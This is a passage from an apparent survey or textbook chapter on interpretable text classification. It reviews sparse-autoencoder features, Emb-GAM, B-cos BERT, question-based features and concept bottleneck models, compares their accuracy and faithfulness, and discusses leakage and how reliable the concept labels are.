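The detector's interface highlights the tokens where a feature is active, but these tokens are not necessarily the words that caused the detection. The autoencoder takes contextual embeddings as input, so the feature's value at "thorough" can depend on the sentence before it.

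Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool that shows the features of a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics. It can rank the features by how often the model makes a particular mistake when they are active, such as labelling science news as business. Five doctoral students who tried it liked the rankings, but often wanted to see the whole article instead of a snippet. If a user copies a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature may respond differently because the rest of the article is missing. Some features had no clear meaning, and one student said the tool would always be limited by the quality of its autoencoders.

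### Different runs, different concepts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if both their encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for a small Pythia model, but only 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000 features. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a single run misses concepts that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides one useful way of dividing up a network's vectors, rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

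Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more training data makes the features more reproducible. They compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data reconstructed the vectors nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have stabilised.

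Ghosh and colleagues also cite two studies that suggest the disagreement between runs is less serious than it looks. One found that the features of different autoencoders span similar spaces, even across language models. The other tried to reconcile that result with Paulo and Belrose's, and found that the unstable features carry little predictive information and fall into the same small groups of directions in each run. The instability would then be a milder form of the problem with the original dimensions, whose axes were arbitrary.

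The detector's reasons are still true, because its logistic regression does add up the features in its list, even if another run would have produced a different list. But a student could get different reasons from two equally accurate detectors, just as the retrained classifiers produced different highlights. Dugan and colleagues started all their autoencoders from Google's released ones, so their results don't show how much the concepts depend on the starting point.

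### Other classifiers and search engines

A general-purpose autoencoder has to describe everything in a text, most of which is irrelevant to any one classification. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) present ClassifSAE, a method that trains an autoencoder together with a small classifier. The classifier has to reproduce a fine-tuned language model's labels from a small subset of the autoencoder's features, which concentrates the evidence for the label in that subset, while the other features help to rebuild the rest of the vector. ClassifSAE also limits the share of texts in which any one feature can be active. It needs only 10,000 to 100,000 sentences, and it found concepts such as cybersecurity and spam in a model that sorts news by topic.

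Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with four other methods on seven language models and four datasets. Its concepts were more coherent, but removing them changed the predictions less than removing those of the best competitor, HI-Concept. They call this a trade-off between readability and causal effect. They measure coherence by using another sentence encoder to compare the sentences that activate a concept, so their measure of readability itself depends on an embedding that people can't read. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) also builds the class labels into the autoencoder's training, but for images.

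Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, applied the method to a search engine that represents each passage by a single vector. Given only the descriptions and strengths of a passage's active features, people picked the right passage out of ten 94% of the time. But the features didn't preserve everything the search engine used. When the team rebuilt each vector from 32 active features, a standard measure of search quality fell to 80% of its original value. Using 128 active features raised this to 90% but made individual features harder to interpret. When a language model had to find the one passage out of ten that did not activate a given feature, its accuracy was 86% with 32 active features and 76% with 128.

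Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use sparse features to study texts rather than classifiers. They run a collection through Llama 3.3 70B and its autoencoder, keep each feature's maximum as Dugan and colleagues do, and look for features that are more common in one set of texts than in another. They found that Grok-4 points out ambiguities in a question more often than nine other language models. Feature descriptions can be wrong here too, so the team rewrote the descriptions of the 200 features that differed most. They then had a language model check every reply for the supposed difference, which can catch false leads caused by bad descriptions.

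## Classifiers designed to keep their features named

The features in the AI-text detectors built on sparse autoencoders were named after training, and some of the names were too broad. Other designers decide what each feature means before they train the classifier, or change the network's arithmetic so that every decision can be divided exactly into contributions from each word. These designs leave less to explain afterwards, but they are usually somewhat less accurate, and a name chosen in advance can still be wrong.

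### One fixed number per phrase

A classifier that averages input embeddings gives every word a fixed contribution, but it does no better than word counts on "not a good film". *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise called Emb-GAM, which lets words influence each other only within short phrases. GAM stands for generalized additive model, which adds up one term per feature. The method has four steps.

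1. List the words and short phrases in the text, up to a chosen length.
2. Run BERT on each phrase by itself and average the token vectors. This gives the phrase p a vector φ(p).
3. Add up the vectors of all the phrases.
4. Train a logistic regression on the total.

The dot product of w with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the log-odds are

z = b + w·(φ(p₁) + … + φ(pₙ)) = b + w·φ(p₁) + … + w·φ(pₙ)

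The 768 entries of φ(p) have no names, but w·φ(p) is a single number that is the same in every text, and rotating w and φ(p) together doesn't change it. After training, an engineer can calculate this number for every phrase in the training data, store the results in a table and delete BERT. Classifying a text then only requires looking up the number for each phrase and adding them up.

If a classifier uses phrases of up to three words, "not a good" has its own number. If "not" adds −0.8, "good" adds 1.2, "not a good" adds −2, the bias is 0.1 and all other phrases add nothing, the log-odds for "not a good film" are −1.5, as in the small model with the extra unit. "Not a bad" can have a positive number, so the classifier can get all four short reviews right. It could not do so with phrases of at most two words, because no phrase would contain both "not" and the adjective.

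An ordinary word-count classifier can count phrases too, but it has to learn a separate weight for each. In one collection of financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases occur only once in the training texts, which is too little to learn from. Emb-GAM learns only the entries of w and uses them to compute a number for every phrase, including phrases absent from the training texts. In a version trained only on shorter phrases, the numbers for three-word phrases correlated strongly with people's ratings of the phrases' sentiment.

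The table gives accuracy in percent. Singh and colleagues chose the phrase length separately for each dataset.

| Classifier | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | SST2 film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and phrases | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| TF-IDF | 84.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 | 89.2 |
| Emb-GAM, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Emb-GAM | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
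| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

On the first three datasets, Emb-GAM closes roughly half of the accuracy gap between counts and BERT. Most of that gain disappears when Emb-GAM uses only single words. The gain also depends on using a BERT already fine-tuned on the task. With the original BERT, accuracy on the tweets fell to 67.1%, and Emb-GAM clearly beat the counts only on Rotten Tomatoes. The financial-news figures for BERT and Emb-GAM may be too high, because the team downloaded a network that others had fine-tuned on the same collection, possibly including some of the test sentences.

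The remaining gap of four to six points is at least partly due to cues outside the phrase. In "not, by any reasonable standard, a good film", no three-word phrase contains both "not" and "good", so "good" adds its full 1.2. Longer phrases would help, but SST2 already has about 109,000 different three-word phrases, and "not" can be any distance from the word it affects.

The table gives exact answers to questions for which attributions give poor ones, though it is too long for anyone to read in full. To calculate exactly how deleting "good" would change the classifier's log-odds, a reader subtracts the numbers for "good", "a good", "not a good" and so on, then adds the numbers for new phrases such as "not a film".

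Singh and colleagues also tried using Emb-GAM for the half of the texts where it was most confident and BERT for the rest. Average accuracy was only half a point below that of BERT alone. This approach takes little compute, but it provides exact explanations only for the easy texts, and people probably want explanations most for the difficult ones.

### An exact sum for each text

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole transformer and lets every word affect every other. It changes the layers so that the tokens' scores always add up to the output.

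Many networks already come close to computing a weighted sum of their inputs. If a network's units set negative numbers to zero, its output for an input x is f(x) = W(x)x + b(x), where the matrix W(x) and the constant b(x) both depend on x. For example, the unit max(0, not + good − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. That output is the sum of 1 from "not", 1 from "good" and −1 that belongs to neither. Every layer of BERT adds such constants, called biases, and there is no obvious way to divide them among the words. W(x) also tends to give large values to words that are irrelevant to the task.

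Wang and colleagues remove all the biases and replace each weighted sum w·x with

(ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is w rescaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If B is 1, the second factor equals 1. If B is larger, the output is high only when x points in nearly the same direction as ŵ. The table shows this for x = (4, 3), which has length 5, and B = 2.

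| ŵ | ŵ·x | Cosine | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Training a B-cos network pushes its weights towards patterns in the input that matter for the task. Researchers first developed these networks for images, and Wang and colleagues use a milder setting, B = 1.5, for text.

Once x is known, the cosine is a number, so the layer multiplies x by fixed weights. In the second row, those weights are (0.8, 0), so the whole 3.2 comes from the first entry. Attention is also a matrix multiplication once its weights are known. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives one matrix for the whole text, and each token's contribution is its part of that matrix times its input embedding. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the idea to networks that process graphs, points out that ordinary networks can be rewritten similarly,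 but that their weights don't generally line up with the input.

The sum is exact, but its terms apply to only one text. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" changes the cosines and the attention weights, so "good" could contribute −0.5 to the original review and 1.2 to "a good film". The contributions therefore cannot be listed in advance, as they can with Emb-GAM, and a token's contribution need not equal the effect of deleting it. Like contextual decomposition, the method also leaves out any effect a word has through the attention weights.

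According to the paper, B-cos BERT was about one point less accurate than ordinary BERT at sorting AG News articles by topic and at detecting hate speech in the HateXplain dataset. In its more detailed results, the gap on HateXplain is about two points (78.6% against 80.8%). On IMDb film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, an increase of about 70% in errors. Further pretraining after the change to the layers raised IMDb accuracy to 91.8%.

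The team tested faithfulness in two ways. The first, an erasure test, removes words and measures the drop in the predicted probability. The second joins two texts with different labels and measures how much of the positive score for each label falls in the text with that label. The second test removes no words, so it avoids the problem of texts with missing words. Higher scores are better on both tests. Attention weights score 50 on the second test because they are the same for both labels.

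| Explanation | Drop, AG News | Drop, IMDb | Drop, HateXplain | Right text, AG News | Right text, IMDb | Right text, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos scores, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 70.3 | 77.6 |
| LIME, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 | 79.3 | 60.0 | 59.1 |
| Sampled Shapley values, ordinary BERT | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| DecompX, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 66.8 |

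DecompX carries each token's share forward through the layers. The B-cos scores come first in every column except the IMDb test with joined reviews, where Shapley values were slightly ahead despite being estimated from only 25 samples per text. Comparing drops between two networks is risky because one may be more sensitive to missing words. The comparison with LIME on the same B-cos network is fairer, and there the B-cos scores lead by 5 to 19 points.

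The cosine factor seems to matter less than the other changes in the erasure test. On HateXplain, scores computed in the same way from ordinary BERT, ignoring its biases, gave a drop of 44.9. The new design with B = 1, which removes the cosine factor, gave 57.2, and the full method gave 59.7. In the test with joined texts, however, the whole improvement came from the cosine factor. Ordinary BERT and the version with B = 1 both scored 70.2, and the full method scored 77.6.

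Five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations of 50 short texts, half from AG News and half from HateXplain. Each text came with a B-cos explanation and three explanations of ordinary BERT's prediction by other methods. The students rated how easily they understood each explanation and how much they agreed with it, on scales from 1 to 5, and gave the B-cos explanations significantly higher ratings on both. But agreement measures plausibility, and raising B concentrates an explanation's scores on fewer words, which makes the highlighted text look tidier whether or not the model's reasons are good.

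A high B can also make the model rely on worse reasons. Of the HateXplain test posts containing the word "black", annotators labelled 49% as toxic. Ordinary BERT flagged 53% of these posts, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 flagged 57%, and one with B = 2.5 flagged 74%. Someone reading the explanations might notice the problem, but would still have to correct the network.

### A written list of questions

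The third design uses answers to yes-or-no questions as features instead of words. A person writes the questions, a language model answers them for each text, and a linear model weighs the answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used this method to predict brain activity. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, smaller language models answered them for every ten-word stretch of the stories, and a linear regression predicted the activity of each small region of the brain from the answers. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.116. This was 26% higher than with an older set of 985 readable features and 5% higher than with BERT's vectors, but 7% lower than with the best vectors from Llama models.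 For one of the three people, just 29 questions did better than all 985 older features.

Because the features were questions, the researchers could also compare the model with what neuroscientists already knew. The question "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?" had large weights in brain regions known to respond to places. On a document-search task, however, 2,000 questions did much worse than BM25, a standard formula based on word counts. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the right document's position in the results, was 0.45 for the questions and 0.77 for BM25. Search often depends on an exact name or term that general questions don't cover.

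The choice of questions matters a great deal. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) automate it in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, to write and answer the questions.

1. The model sees the labels and some examples, and writes ten yes-or-no features.
2. It checks every training text against all ten, and a logistic regression learns their weights.
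3. The program finds which classes the regression confuses, how often each feature is present in each class, and how accuracy changes without each feature.
4. The model sees these results and writes a new list, which keeps the useful features and replaces the others.
5. The program adopts the new list only if it improves accuracy in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training texts. It then returns to step 4, for 15 rounds in all.

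The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over three splits of the data. In direct prompting, the model simply chooses a label.

| Dataset | TF-IDF | First list | Evolved list | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| GoEmotions, 7 emotions | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HELOC, credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

The team used only 500 texts per dataset, about 400 for training and 100 for testing, so a single text changes a test score by one point. The evolved list's lead of 2.3 points over direct prompting on GoEmotions could easily be chance. Small training sets also lower TF-IDF's scores, as Zschache and Hartwig's results showed. It isn't clear whether texts that helped shape the evolved list also appear in the test splits, which would inflate its scores.

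The impressive credit result is only weak evidence about text, because the HELOC data are tables of numbers that the team wrote out in words. The evolved features are thresholds, such as whether an applicant's revolving debt is above 40, which a few lines of code could check without a language model. TF-IDF is a weak competitor here because it treats "41" and "42" as unrelated words. The natural comparison would be a simple model trained on the original numbers, the kind of data Rudin has in mind, but the paper doesn't include one. Direct prompting is also a weak baseline, since the model called 81% of applicants risky on a test set where half were.

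Many of the features for real text are close to word lists. One feature for GoEmotions is "Contains anxiety/worry-related words: nervous, worried, anxious, scared, terrified". The features take this form because the instructions require ones that the model can check directly, and exclude counting and subjective judgement. Such features are easy to verify but make little use of the language model's ability to understand a sentence. They may also be one reason the evolved list scores more than eight points below direct prompting on AG News.

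### Training the concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network whose predictions must pass through a layer of named units. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) build one for text without calling a language model for every document.

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. The four datasets have between 208 and 476 concepts each.
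2. A sentence encoder turns every text and every concept into a vector, and their dot product is the text's score for that concept.
3. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text's label.
4. A pretrained network such as RoBERTa, with one added unit per concept, learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear classifier learns to predict the label from the units, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

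The accuracy is close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned network.

| Network | SST2 | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, no correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concepts, with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

Sun and colleagues say the correction repairs wrong scores, and it probably does repair some, but it also changes what the units mean. If a reviewer writes "expensive, but worth every penny" and gives a good rating, the correction sets the target for "overpriced" to zero, whatever the text says about prices. A new review has no label, so the network has to predict the overall verdict to set the unit's activation. The explanation "negative because overpriced" is then partly backwards, because the predicted verdict helps determine the "overpriced" score.

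Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as a learned concept containing more information about the label than the true concept does. Suppose half of all reviews are negative, and half of the reviews in each class complain about prices. A true record of these complaints contains no information about the label. A unit that activates only for complaints in negative reviews contains 0.31 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't lower accuracy.

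In an experiment with the restaurant reviews, switching off the "overpriced" unit changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews clearly said something was overpriced. Sun and colleagues take this as support for the unit's name, but the second model found no clear complaint about prices in the other reviews, which number more than 500. It may have missed some complaints.

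People read the texts with the highest values for a unit and rated how well the unit's name fit. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an earlier approach. This test can't reveal the leakage described above, because the raters don't see the reviews that complain about prices but leave the unit inactive.

### What each design names and costs

| Design | What has a name | What stays opaque | Cost of classifying a text |
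|---|---|---|---|
| Emb-GAM | Words and short phrases, each with one fixed number | Why BERT's vector gives a phrase that number | Table lookups |
| B-cos | Tokens, each with a number for one text | Why the network computes this matrix for this text | One run of a BERT-sized network |
| Questions | About ten questions with fixed weights | How the language model reaches each answer | One call to a language model |
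| Concept bottleneck | Hundreds of concepts with fixed weights | How the network computes each concept's value | One run of a BERT-sized network |

Emb-GAM is the only one of these classifiers that needs no neural network after training, and its remaining opacity is the least troubling. Nobody may know why "not a good" has the number −2, but an auditor can see the number and change it. B-cos explanations are about nine times as fast to compute as those from DecompX, the fastest alternative the team tested. But they identify only tokens in a particular text, not the property that the network detected, such as negated praise.

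Questions can describe such a property, but using them takes more computation. Benara and colleagues originally needed a separate language-model call for each of the 674 questions. They then trained a RoBERTa model to answer all of them at once. Its answers predicted brain activity almost as well but matched the language model's only 88.5% of the time. Butler and colleagues put all ten questions into one prompt, so classifying a text takes a single call, as with direct prompting, but evolving the list for ten rounds takes about 5,000 calls.

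### Has the opacity only moved?

Critics can object that the question-based design leaves the hard part unexplained. A sum of ten terms is easy to read, but the ten numbers in it come from a language model with billions of parameters, and nobody can trace how the model produced them.

A person can check the model's answers without knowing how it produced them. Anyone can read a post and say whether it contains a threat, which is not possible for the 300th entry of an ordinary embedding such as a BERT vector. A rejected applicant can also dispute an answer. If the list wrongly shows that the applicant has recently fallen behind on a loan, a clerk can change the 1 to a 0 and add up the score again.

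The models' yes-or-no answers need checking. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of texts, each with its own yes-or-no question. Average accuracy was fairly high, but on "Is the input about math research?" the models did little better than guessing. The texts that weren't about math research came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models labeled most of them as math research. Small error rates also add up across questions. If each of ten answers is right 88.5% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right for only about 29% of texts. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that earlier methods ignore how uncertain such labels are, and propose giving less reliable labels less influence in training.

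Checking the answers by hand is practical when there are few questions. Ten questions applied to 100 texts produce 1,000 answers, which two people could check in a few days. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, use up to 13,914 questions to compare and search texts of any kind, and acknowledge that inspecting all of them by hand is difficult. To reduce the reading, they replace specific questions with more general ones that follow from them. But some of the general questions are vague, such as whether an article is "concerned with enhancing understanding or skills", and two careful readers could disagree about the answer.

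In this system, a language model answers the questions only for training examples. Small regression models then predict the answers from an ordinary embedding of the text, so the features still depend on a vector that people can't read. Each prediction is the probability of a yes, and the system worked best when anything above about 0.3 counted as a yes. It therefore records a yes for many questions where the predicted probability favours no, and Oda and colleagues warn that people might answer such questions differently. The threshold that produces the most useful features evidently doesn't produce the most accurate answers.

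Leakage is also possible when a language model answers the questions directly. Given a furious review that doesn't mention a long wait, a model may still answer yes to "Does the text mention a long wait?" because similar reviews often do. If such errors point toward the correct label, they make the classifier more accurate, and finding that 95% of the answers are right would not rule them out. Butler and colleagues' prompt for answering the questions doesn't mention the classes, which should help, but it asks all ten questions together, so one answer can influence the next.

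One could test for this by having people answer the same questions for a few hundred texts and giving the classifier their answers instead of the model's. If accuracy drops, the model's answers probably contained information the questions don't cover. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a similar comparison for concept bottlenecks, starting with the concepts least related to the label and checking whether the learned versions predict the label better than the true ones do. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) address the opacity directly by training small transformers that convert exactly into readable Python code, but nobody could yet replace a large language model with one.

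The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for a short list of concrete questions, and the design is most useful when a word search couldn't answer them. For the post that wanted believers in a god to leave so that the meeting could continue "for the grown ups only", a useful question would be "Does the post treat its target as childish?" A language model can probably answer that where a word count can't, and a moderator who doubts the answer can settle it by reading one sentence.
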